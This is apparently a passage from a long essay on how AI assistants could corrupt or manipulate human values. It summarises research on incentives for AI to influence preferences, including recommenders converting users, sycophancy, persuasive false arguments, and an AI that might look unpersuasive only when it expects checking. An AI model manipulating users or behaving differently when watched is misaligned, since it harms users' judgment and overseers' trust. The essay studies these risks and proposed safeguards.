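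Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, made this argument in 2018 in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. It starts from two common failures of machine-learning systems. A system that reads road signs well in sunshine may misread them in snow, because its training data contained little snow. Engineers call this distributional shift. The system may also mistake a stop sign for a speed limit after someone adds a few carefully placed stickers. That is an adversarial example, an input that someone finds by searching for whatever makes the system fail. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of similar problems. The argument goes roughly like this:

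1. People's values developed in a limited range of situations, and outside that range they may give wrong or essentially random answers.
2. An AI that tries to help people will often take them outside that range.
3. Neither the AI nor the people can reliably tell when their values have stopped working.
4. So the AI can corrupt their values by accident.

Dai describes several ways the second step could happen. AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could invent options that part of a person can't resist, like stronger versions of today's addictive games. It could also write, at people's request, moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

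Suppose the assistant offers the daughter a fourth option, a device in her father's flat that talks to him all day in his late wife's voice. The daughter's sense of what is kind and what is deceitful developed when only his wife could speak to him in that voice. So she may find the idea grotesque one day and touching a few days later, and the assistant learns little about her values from either reaction.

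Dai also warns that an AI trying to work out what people most want could in effect be searching for adversarial examples. Suppose one in 10,000 possible arguments about her father is wrong but would convince almost anyone. A friend who thinks of ten arguments and offers the most convincing will find one of these about once in 1,000 attempts. An assistant that considers 50,000 arguments and offers the most convincing will find at least one more than 99% of the time. The assistant can mislead her this way without anyone designing it to, if it judges arguments by how it predicts she will react.

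The second premise is empirical and hard to dispute. The first is partly empirical. Researchers could ask people about the voice device and about ordinary carers, several times and in different words. If the answers about the device varied more, that would support the claim about random answers. But a stable answer to an unfamiliar question could also be wrong, and no experiment can show this unless we already know the right answer. The third premise has the same problem.

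Unfamiliar cases can also improve people's values. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares people's intuitions about familiar cases to training data, and much of philosophy to extending concepts beyond those cases. This sometimes means revising the old practice, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine decides it is wrong. Dai's argument gives good reason to expect such changes to be error-prone, but it doesn't show which ones are errors.

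Moral instinct may help people catch some of the worst mistakes. If a theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people would bring a golden age, most people will be horrified and distrust the theory. But instinct developed in a limited range of situations. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient, few players would have a trustworthy instinct about whether it was acceptable to switch the game off. Leaving it running isn't obviously safer, since the creatures might be suffering.

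The other problem in Dai's essay is that some AIs will corrupt people's values on purpose, to benefit their owners. A well-meaning assistant would have to protect its user from them, and Dai thinks the attackers have the advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people by checking whether they now accept the values it was trying to instil. An AI learning to defend people has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to specify the difference. Cutting the user off from all outside contact would protect them but badly damage their moral development.

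### Training an AI to argue well about ethics

A developer who tries to prevent persuasive bad arguments by making the AI better at philosophy may end up making its bad arguments more persuasive. The obvious method is to have the AI write arguments, ask professional philosophers to grade them, and train it towards the arguments with high grades. This rewards whatever convinces philosophers. The AI can raise its grades by reasoning better or by hiding its weak steps more skilfully, and the grades will reflect the difference only if the philosophers can spot it.

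In mathematics, a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however well written it is. Philosophy has few answers that anyone can check like this. Expert graders might resist rhetoric better than most people. But the human judges in Sharma, Tong and colleagues' study became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though the questions had right answers.

Graders' standards can also change. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars who assessed anonymised philosophical responses. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether they had learned to see what the AI's answers lacked or had moved the standard to keep AI below it.

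A developer could try to train the AI not to be persuasive when it is wrong, by penalising it whenever it won approval for a provably false answer. The AI might then become convincing mainly when it was right. However, the penalty could apply only where someone can prove the error, so the developer would have to hope that the habit carried over to ethics. The AI might instead learn to seem unpersuasive whenever it expected a check. The training would also need a supply of convincing falsehoods, and an AI that could produce them would itself be dangerous. It is unclear whether the method would reduce the risk or add to it.

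Another approach is to make more of philosophy checkable. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It records each argument's premises, an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and objections to that claim. It also checks arguments in formal logic with Lean, a proof checker.

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. If children owe their parents whatever care they received, and the daughter's father nursed her through a long illness, then she owes him nursing. If children owe their parents only what they have promised, and she has promised nothing, then she doesn't. Both arguments are valid. Writing them out this way exposes the premise each conclusion depends on, which she might have missed in a fluent essay, but she still has to decide which premise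 to accept.

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, discusses two more ambitious plans. In the first, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. This produces AIs somewhat better at philosophy than their graders, which then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on whether people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, as most readers of a great philosopher seem able to do. But if the first graders tend to be persuaded by a certain kind of bad argument, later graders may inherit that tendency. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

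In a podcast discussion, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that AIs grading AIs would work as well as it needs to. The same discussion raises the opposite danger, that graders would reject moral conclusions that seem weird to humans and so lock in something mediocre. Graders that are hard to fool may also be slow to accept good moral arguments that are new to them.

The other plan, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, avoids human grading. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different approaches to reasoning, such as how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity. They would test which does best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask that AI the moral questions. Removing the reward for pleasing philosophers is a big improvement. But the plan assumes that good methods in those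 subjects are also good methods in ethics, which Carlsmith questioned in the case of simplicity. If the right moral view depends on starting from the right intuitions, an AI could be excellent at forecasting and still start from the wrong ones.

### The case for optimism

Optimists can reply that an assistant needn't have moral views to promote. It could set out the positions on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections and so on, then leave the conclusion to the user. This would be a great help, since human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of such an account. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill favours a similar approach, in which AIs would have prosocial drives and could help users reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral view.

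The difficulty is the size of the map. If every argument has three objections, every objection has three replies, and the map goes ten levels down, the last level alone has 59,049 entries. Somebody has to choose which branches the daughter sees and in what order, and even a neutral assistant would have to make those choices. Philosophers who have read the same literature also reach different conclusions, so even a complete map wouldn't settle much. Many people would be tempted to ask the assistant for its answer. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research and welcomes this, but notes that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. If arguments appear much faster than people can read them, people will depend on AI to decide which deserve attention.

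A bolder reply is that AI may reason about ethics better than people do. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to answer the big moral questions correctly, and thinks that even AIs that fell short would probably get closer to the answers than humans. One reason is that philosophy needs few experiments, so an AI could make a lot of progress just by thinking quickly and at length. Another is an analogy with human evolution, which selected for reproduction rather than philosophical insight but still produced a general ability to reason that works on philosophy. Developers could aim at that ability directly. AIs might also lack some human biases, such as caring too little about the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

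The 60% is a personal estimate, and Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges a gap in the analogy. Better reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent, so an AI that starts with bad values could end up with bad values that are consistent with each other. AIs also learn many of their intuitions from human writing, so they would pick up the weaknesses that worry Dai along with the wisdom.

Still, the relevant comparison in practice may be with the people who would otherwise decide. Political leaders are often rushed, self-interested and no better at philosophy than their voters. An AI could fall well short of an ideal philosopher and still improve on them. Carlsmith takes the philosophical side of alignment seriously in his essay, but also rejects the idea that alignment requires AIs that people would trust to rule the universe. Comparing AI with actual leaders seems fair, but leaders would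 use different AIs, and an agreeable AI could give each leader the answers they already liked.

Optimists also point out that everyone's moral views depend on which country they grew up in, which teacher they happened to have and which speaker they heard first. People also hold some views because those views win respect, but rarely admit it, since they would lose the respect by doing so. If all this counts as ordinary reflection, it is unclear why a conversation with an AI should count as corruption. Dai grants that new addictions and other risky inventions would appear without AI, but expects AI by default to accelerate them more than the understanding needed to handle them.

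### Does skill in philosophy keep up with skill in persuasion?

Dai's worry is most serious if AIs become persuasive long before they become wise. Training favours skills with quick, easily obtained feedback. Persuasion is one, since a developer can measure someone's opinion before and after a conversation, but philosophy has no comparable measure. AI already persuades people through text better than human experts do. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai and Moorhouse discuss whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Optimists hope it won't, because the same general intelligence may support both sets of skills.

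Researchers could test part of this by planting errors in arguments. The errors would be ones that don't depend on anyone's moral views, such as a word that changes meaning halfway through. Researchers would measure how often a model finds such errors, and how often it can get philosophers to accept an argument that contains one. Suppose that, over several generations of models, the share of errors found rose from 40% to 80% while the share of philosophers fooled stayed at 20%. That would favour the optimists. If the share of philosophers fooled rose much faster than the share of errors found, that would favour Dai. The test covers only reasoning, so it would miss an AI that argued flawlessly from bad starting points.

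### Can people undo the mistakes?

A moral error matters less if people can find it and reverse it. The daughter can unplug the voice device, though her father may by then be attached to it. A government that had given an AI-designed institution control of its army might find it much harder to reverse course. People whose values have changed, like the readers of Carlsmith's novel, may also not want to go back.

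The evidence so far is about factual beliefs, such as the planted conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues' participants gave up after a rebuttal. To test moral views, researchers could persuade people of a minor moral view with a subtly flawed argument, show them the flaw some months later, and count how many returned to their old view. Those who kept the new view might have found better reasons for it in the meantime, so the researchers would need a comparison group that had heard a sound argument for the same view. Records of how often hospitals or councils reverse decisions they made with AI advice would also help, because people who change their minds can't always change the decision.

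This disagreement affects how fast AI development should go. If mistakes are hard to undo, there is a strong case for slowing down until people understand better what good philosophical reasoning is. Someone more optimistic might prefer to delay any pause until AI is capable enough to help with that work. But AI that is good at persuasion and poor at philosophy could make the work harder by introducing plausible mistakes.

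### Is unaided reflection a fair comparison?

A fair comparison between AI-assisted reflection and what people do now, including the status-seeking and the accidents, should consider how errors are distributed as well as the average quality of the advice. Suppose 10,000 families take advice on the same kind of moral question from their own relatives and friends, and each family independently has a 30% chance of being misled. About 3,000 families go wrong, and the other 7,000 can disagree with them. Now suppose they all follow one AI, which has a 10% chance of being wrong about that kind of question. The expected number of misled families falls to 1,000, but there is a 90% chance that none is misled and a 10% chance that all of them are. If all are misled, no family has a different answer that might make the others think again.

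An experiment could compare people who think about an unfamiliar moral question alone, with friends, or with one of several AIs that different companies trained on different data. The researchers would vary things that shouldn't matter, such as which consideration comes first, and measure how much each group's conclusions change. If conclusions changed less with AI help, that would suggest unaided reflection is a poor standard to protect. The researchers would also have to check whether conclusions depended on which AI people used, because an AI that talked everyone into the same view would make the order of the considerations irrelevant.

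## Judging AI behaviour by what people thought before the AI influenced them

One safeguard is to judge the assistant by what the daughter thought before their first conversation, which it did not influence, instead of by her later approval. A pre-influence judgment is a person's evaluation from before the AI affected them, or the evaluation they would have reached without its influence. If only these judgments count, an AI can't raise its score by changing how the person evaluates it.

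The safeguard is meant to remove influence incentives. An AI has an influence incentive when the best strategy for its objective includes changing the person's preferences. One example is the assistant that gained by turning an adventurous eater into someone who always orders a burger and fries.

### A model in which the judge can change

The standard model of an AI that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world changes with some probability, and a fixed rule scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed rule with a person whose scoring can change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

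- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges things.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the AI takes action a.
- R, the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at a step.

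Because T includes θ′, an action can change the person as well as the world. Two versions of the same person can score the same event differently, and the model doesn't determine which score should count, so the developer has to decide.

In the main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist when the AI shows him the theories and stays one for as long as it keeps doing so. If the AI leaves him alone, he remains his ordinary self or goes back to it. Ordinary Bob gives −100 to a step of conspiracy content and +10 to a step of being left alone. Converted Bob gives them +100 and −100 respectively. Each version of Bob scores every step, including those at which he is the other version.

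Suppose there are ten steps, and compare showing Bob the content every time with never showing it:

- Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The first exposure costs 100 points and the other nine earn 100 each, for a total of 800. Leaving him alone earns 100.
- Final reward scores every step by the preferences he ends up with. Converting him earns 1,000, and leaving him alone earns 100.
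- Initial reward scores every step by the preferences he started with. Converting him earns −1,000, and leaving him alone earns 100.

Of the three, only initial reward is higher when the AI leaves Bob alone. Under real-time reward, the first exposure is 110 points worse than doing nothing, but each later one is 90 points better, so two later steps more than make up the difference. A stronger objection from ordinary Bob would only delay this. If he gave the first exposure −10,000, the AI would need 112 later steps to come out ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if nobody can undo the influence, and the changed person gives higher scores on average in the long run, influencing them earns more real-time reward once the AI plans far enough ahead. They think recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over long periods have roughly the real-time reward objective.

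A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This reply assumes that it makes sense to add up a person's scores over time, and that 100 points from ordinary Bob are worth the same as 100 from converted Bob. Ordinary Bob can't solve the problem by exaggerating his objection, because converted Bob could exaggerate his approval.

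Final reward is even more permissive. It favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, because by the end of that step he gives it +100. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to training on people's ratings, since people rate a reply after reading it, and they see sycophancy as one result.

### How the earlier judgment goes wrong

Initial reward handles Bob's case well, but it can still lead an AI to change people in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but once he was one, he would hate it.

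Under initial reward, the best strategy is to push Derek into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step −10. The AI isn't rewarded for changing his preferences, but they change anyway when he gets what he originally wanted. The same could happen to the daughter if, at the start, she wanted above all to nurse her father herself. An assistant that served only that wish would still be helping her do it three years later, however bitter she had become.

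Initial reward can also cause lock-in, where the AI keeps a person's preferences as they were when it learned them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI's best strategy is to go on showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he loses interest by chance. Retraining the AI on his current preferences every few months might not help, because he would probably ask for more of the same.

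A more surprising kind of lock-in appears in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a human player and a robot make onion soup. Apart from the score, the player starts out caring only about delivering plates, but players come to like whatever job they do. If the robot's objective is to satisfy the player's initial preferences, it has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise their score, because a player who came to like onions would deliver fewer plates. The player's later preferences no longer determine how well the robot has done, but they still affect what the player does, so the robot still has a reason to control them. Similarly, an assistant that served the daughter's original wish to take her father in would have a reason to talk her out of visiting the care home.

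Sometimes the earlier judgment is worse because it is less informed. In another example, a new user of a news app scores clickbait higher than ordinary news. After seeing some clickbait, the user realises that the recommendations are poor and scores the app lower. Under initial reward, the app should serve clickbait forever, since only the new user's scores count. Final reward favours ordinary news because it uses the scores the user gives after learning this.

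In the model, this kind of learning looks the same as Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do but would be glad of once she had some energy. They give tired Diana the same scores as ordinary Bob, and energised Diana the same scores as converted Bob. The two cases are then mathematically identical, so any formula that uses only the scores must either allow both kinds of influence or forbid both. Anyone who wants the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone has to judge which changes are legitimate. That judgment was also missing in the case of the man who came to like the neighbours he had been raised to despise.

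### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which are meant to keep the advantages of initial reward without its faults. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score the person would give step t when in cognitive state θ, and Σ is the sum over the steps. The person's cognitive state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Bob starts as his ordinary self, Derek starts out ambitious, and the news reader is new to the app.

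| Objective | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t) | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Σ R(θ, t), weighting each θ by its probability at step t if the AI does nothing | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
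| Constrained real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t), provided that θ develops exactly as it would if the AI did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ R(θ, t) for one θ that the developer picks | Depends on θ | Depends on θ | Depends on θ |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every reachable θ must give the policy at least as high a total as doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

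Under final reward, the AI follows an odd strategy with Derek. It encourages him until the last step and then stops, which brings back the ambitious Derek, who approves of the earlier poetry.

The natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. This prevents some lock-in, because the standard keeps up with changes that would have happened anyway. It doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the AI. It also treats unaided development as the best the person can do, although people may stay ignorant or prejudiced without help.

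Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI to influence the person at all. This is safe but very restrictive, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it allowed the AI only to do nothing. If beliefs count as part of a cognitive state, the constraint would stop the assistant from mentioning that a blood pressure tablet might be causing the father's falls. It would also rule out teaching and therapy, whose main purpose is to influence people.

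Myopic reward is meant to prevent influence by stopping the AI from planning ahead. A short horizon rules out schemes that take many steps and makes influence less worthwhile if the benefits come later. An AI that plans for fewer than three steps has no reason to convert Bob under real-time reward. But a short horizon also leaves out later harms, which is why the myopic news app serves clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. So no horizon is safe in general, and a myopic assistant would also be worse at anything that needs planning.

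Privileged reward lets the developer choose one version of the person as the judge, such as an idealized version. Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as an example. Choosing the version is difficult, and it is the old problem of choosing an idealization procedure. Choosing the ambitious Derek as the judge would also lead to the same unhappy poet.

### Acting only when every version of the person agrees

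ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing, under the reward function of every cognitive state θ the person could reach. Among these policies, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

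This rule allows influence that everyone would welcome, which the no-influence constraint forbids. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because a single exposure lowers ordinary Bob's total by 110. Tired Diana can veto the nudge for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, people should consider whether to build the system at all.

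Versions of the person that only bad influence could produce also have a veto. If an assistant could talk the daughter into despising her father, the version of her who despises him could veto any help for him, even if the assistant never intended to create that version. A more persuasive AI can produce more versions of her, so the rule would usually permit it to do less. That is partly reassuring, but the most capable assistants might hardly be allowed to give advice.

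Agreement between all the versions doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation −1. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration. He then aims for three units and, because he always falls one short of his target, drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so making him anxious satisfies ParetoUD. But the anxious Charlie, who has to live with the change, rates his new situation −5. The rule doesn't account for this because it compares two policies from one version's viewpoint at a time. The anxious version is anxious under both policies, so the comparison leaves out the harm of making him anxious.

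### Giving no credit for changing the person

The no-influence constraint fails because it forbids too much. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the AI influence people but give it no credit for what it gains by doing so. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. The method works roughly like this:

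1. The designers draw a causal diagram, with arrows from the AI's action to its effects and from those effects to the reward.
2. They mark the delicate parts, such as the user's preferences.
3. They choose a default action and estimate how the delicate parts would develop after it.
4. They score every other action as though the delicate parts had developed in that default way.

Ordinary training scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward and Z(a) is how the delicate parts turn out after a. A path-specific objective scores it by U(a, Z(d)), where d is the default action. The AI still gets credit for effects on the reward that don't pass through the delicate parts.

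Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific robot calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. An assistant trained like this wouldn't set out to change the daughter's preferences, but it would make use of any change it caused by accident.

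The method should also remove the cooking robot's reason to keep the player away from onions. The robot would calculate its score as if the player's preferences followed their default course, both in what the player later does and in how the player judges it. The method doesn't help in Derek's case, because the calculation treats him as still ambitious and so still counts his poetry as a success.

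An AI with no reason to change people may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate parts to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to harm them. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under any amount of fumbling. Preferences lacked this stability in their own experiment, a simulated recommendation system with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change.

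They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since many influences already pull people in different directions. The daughter's half-formed view about care homes is probably less stable, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that it is easy to change opinions people aren't sure of.

Deciding what to mark as delicate in a conversation is also hard. If the daughter's beliefs are delicate, the assistant gets no credit for telling her about the tablet, because its score assumes that she never learned of it and never called the doctor. If only her values are delicate, the assistant can earn credit for anything it achieves through her beliefs, including what it achieves by choosing which true things to tell her. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

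### Estimating what people would want without the AI

Natural shifts reward, the no-influence constraint and path-specific objectives all require an estimate of how the person would have developed without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. The most principled is to simulate a trustworthy default policy and see how preferences change under it. A simpler method is to assume a rule for how preferences usually drift. The crudest is to assume that preferences stay fixed, which reintroduces the risk of lock-in.

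Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried the simulation approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to know how users' preferences would develop if users could see and consider all the available content. Nobody has data on such people, so they instead used the preferences that users would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. They then trained a model on 7,500 histories of what simulated users saw and chose, to infer the preferences behind each choice and predict how those preferences would change under a new recommender. The inference relied on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.

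The researchers used this to give the recommender a new objective. It gave equal weight to how well recommendations suited the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The researchers compared this recommender with one that planned ahead to maximise engagement alone, which had pushed nearly all users towards the same preferences. With the new objective, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but the score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the score by natural preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57.

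Those figures come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. Training on the learned model instead gave similar results, which is encouraging because a company would want to test a recommender before real people use it. The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It ranked them correctly, but it estimated that the manipulative, engagement-only recommender would score 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. The researchers also used only simulated users, in a setting they deliberately built to reward manipulation.

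Random recommendations are a reasonable stand-in for having no recommender, but an assistant has no obvious equivalent. Random answers would confuse the daughter, and if the assistant gave no answers, she would turn to her brother, a search engine or a care home's brochure. Each of these would also have influenced her, so the result depends on which one the company treats as the baseline.

### Judging by final preferences, with limits on influence

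Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about whose judgment should count. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape preferences, so the task is to govern this influence. Their version of the model separates beliefs from preferences and divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants to practical goals, identity and values. It also distinguishes what the AI does from how its designers have it present things. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints.

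One of Kanwal and Tran's constraints is reflective endorsement, written D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε. Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ when looking back from θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. They propose it because people come to regret some things they enjoyed at the time and to value others that felt like sacrifices. That is true, but the constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Converted Bob has no complaints about his conversion, so his case easily meets the constraint. An AI that expects someone to be dissatisfied can meet it by behaving better or by changing the person's preferences.

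Whether the proposal prevents manufactured endorsement therefore depends on its other constraints:

- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the person's preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them. With a tight limit, this rules out converting Bob.
- Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences don't grow on average. This rules out false conspiracy theories. It could also rule out selective presentation on factual questions, if somebody compared the daughter's confidence with the full set of evidence.
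- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- Empowerment means keeping the person's options open when the AI is unsure what they want, so the assistant shouldn't hurry the daughter into signing a contract.

Together, these would make manipulation difficult when it is large, sudden or reliant on false beliefs. Smaller influence on a question of value could pass all of them. Epistemic integrity explicitly excludes moral disagreement, so it doesn't cover the remark that being a good daughter is different from being a nurse. A limit on how far preferences may move gives little protection when the decision is close, because a small change is enough to settle it. Inner coherence may even encourage steering, since the assistant could reduce the daughter's conflict by persuading her to care less about her father.

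Kanwal and Tran's definition of bounded influence also has a gap. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under the baseline, and opposite shifts can cancel out in such an average, as in the comparison with deliberative polls. If an assistant is equally likely to move the daughter ten points towards the care home or ten points away from it, depending on which topic it raises first, the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

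The proposal relies mostly on bounded influence to protect against manufactured endorsement, so it brings back a pre-influence standard. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to specify. They suggest the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where a person's existing course involves something like addiction, because helping may require a big change.

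They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. The criticism is fair in cases like Bob's and Diana's, although the rule chooses something better whenever every version of the person agrees. Their own constraints avoid the problem by letting the developer decide how much disagreement and influence to tolerate. That makes the system more useful, but the developer then has to justify those limits.

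### People who already use AI every day

All these methods require either a time before the AI's influence or an estimate of how things would have gone without it. Suppose the daughter had already been talking through her decisions with an assistant for three years when her father fell. Several different views could then count as what she thought "before".

What she thought at the start of the latest conversation is the easiest baseline to record. But earlier conversations have influenced it, and a standard that resets each time can let small changes accumulate. If a rule allowed an assistant to move her by half a point a month, measured from her position at the start of that month, she could move 18 points in three years without the assistant breaking the rule.

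Another possible baseline is what she thought before she used any AI. Those views are out of date, since her father was well then, and holding her to them would be a form of lock-in. Someone who started using an assistant at twelve also has no adult preferences from before then.

The remaining option is to ask what the daughter would think now if she had never used an AI assistant. To estimate this, researchers could study people who don't use AI, but those people may differ from her in other ways and are probably still exposed to AI through their friends and newspapers. A company could randomly withhold its assistant from some users and compare them with the rest. But many of those users would switch to a competitor's assistant, so the company would mostly learn how the two assistants' influence differs. It would also learn only about averages, while the daughter's case depends on what she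 in particular would have thought.

The assistant can't estimate the person's original preferences from its own memory. Farquhar and colleagues require that the baseline, which is how a person's preferences would develop by default, doesn't depend on anything the AI does. If the assistant reconstructs the original preferences from its notes, its earlier replies have helped shape that baseline, and it can improve its score by influencing what the notes contain.

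A narrower version of the idea is more practical. The daughter could write down what she thinks about her father's care before she first raises it with the assistant, and keep the note where the assistant can't edit it. This wouldn't undo three years of influence on how she thinks, but it would show how her views changed during the conversations about his care.

She would probably write in the note that she isn't sure. The formal model assumes that people already have a score for everything that might happen, and Carroll and colleagues' objectives have problems even under that assumption. Real people often ask for advice because they have no such scores. Before the first conversation, the daughter mostly has a list of concerns, such as her father's falls, her marriage and the years he spent looking after her. If one of them has disappeared from her reasons two weeks later, she can see that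 from the note and ask herself why, but she can't learn from it how much weight that concern should have had.

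## Binding oneself in advance against later steering

The daughter's note can show her that one of her concerns has disappeared, but she can still ignore the note. She could add an instruction, for example that nobody should let her sign a care home contract until she has asked her father what he wants, even if she later insists there is no need. This would be a Ulysses contract, an instruction a person gives now to override their own later wishes in stated circumstances.

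### Odysseus and his crew

In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to keep him there however much he begs. When he hears the song he struggles to get free, but the crew row on until the ship is out of range.

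Odysseus has the advantage of knowing what the danger is and when it will come. The song also stops affecting him once the ship has passed, so he can then judge the plan clearly. His crew can't hear the song, so it can't sway them.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied self-binding in the 1950s as a bargaining tactic, since people who visibly give up the option to back down make their threats and promises more believable. He later applied the idea to people's conflicts with themselves. In one example, a pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she begs for it. Schelling didn't think it was obvious which request the doctor should follow.

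In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people bind themselves only if they change something in the outside world that makes them more likely to carry out a later decision. Giving a friend the car keys before a party counts, but resolving not to drive doesn't. By this standard, the daughter's instruction binds her only if someone or something else enforces it.

### How psychiatry uses the idea

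In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well records which treatments they would want or refuse in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, the person also consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and can't revoke that consent in the circumstances the directive describes. It is mostly intended for conditions that come and go, such as bipolar disorder. Someone who is becoming manic may refuse all help while damaging their finances and relationships, and the law often lets clinicians intervene only once there is a risk of serious harm. The directive lets clinicians act on earlier signs that the person has chosen.

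The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, and Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe how it works:

1. The person, who must be at least 16, writes the directive with their clinician. An independent doctor checks that they have capacity, meaning the ability to make this decision.
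2. The directive states which signs activate it, what treatment the person wants and for how long, when the document expires, and whom to contact.
3. When the signs appear, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment.
4. To change or revoke the directive, the person has to meet the same conditions as when they made it.

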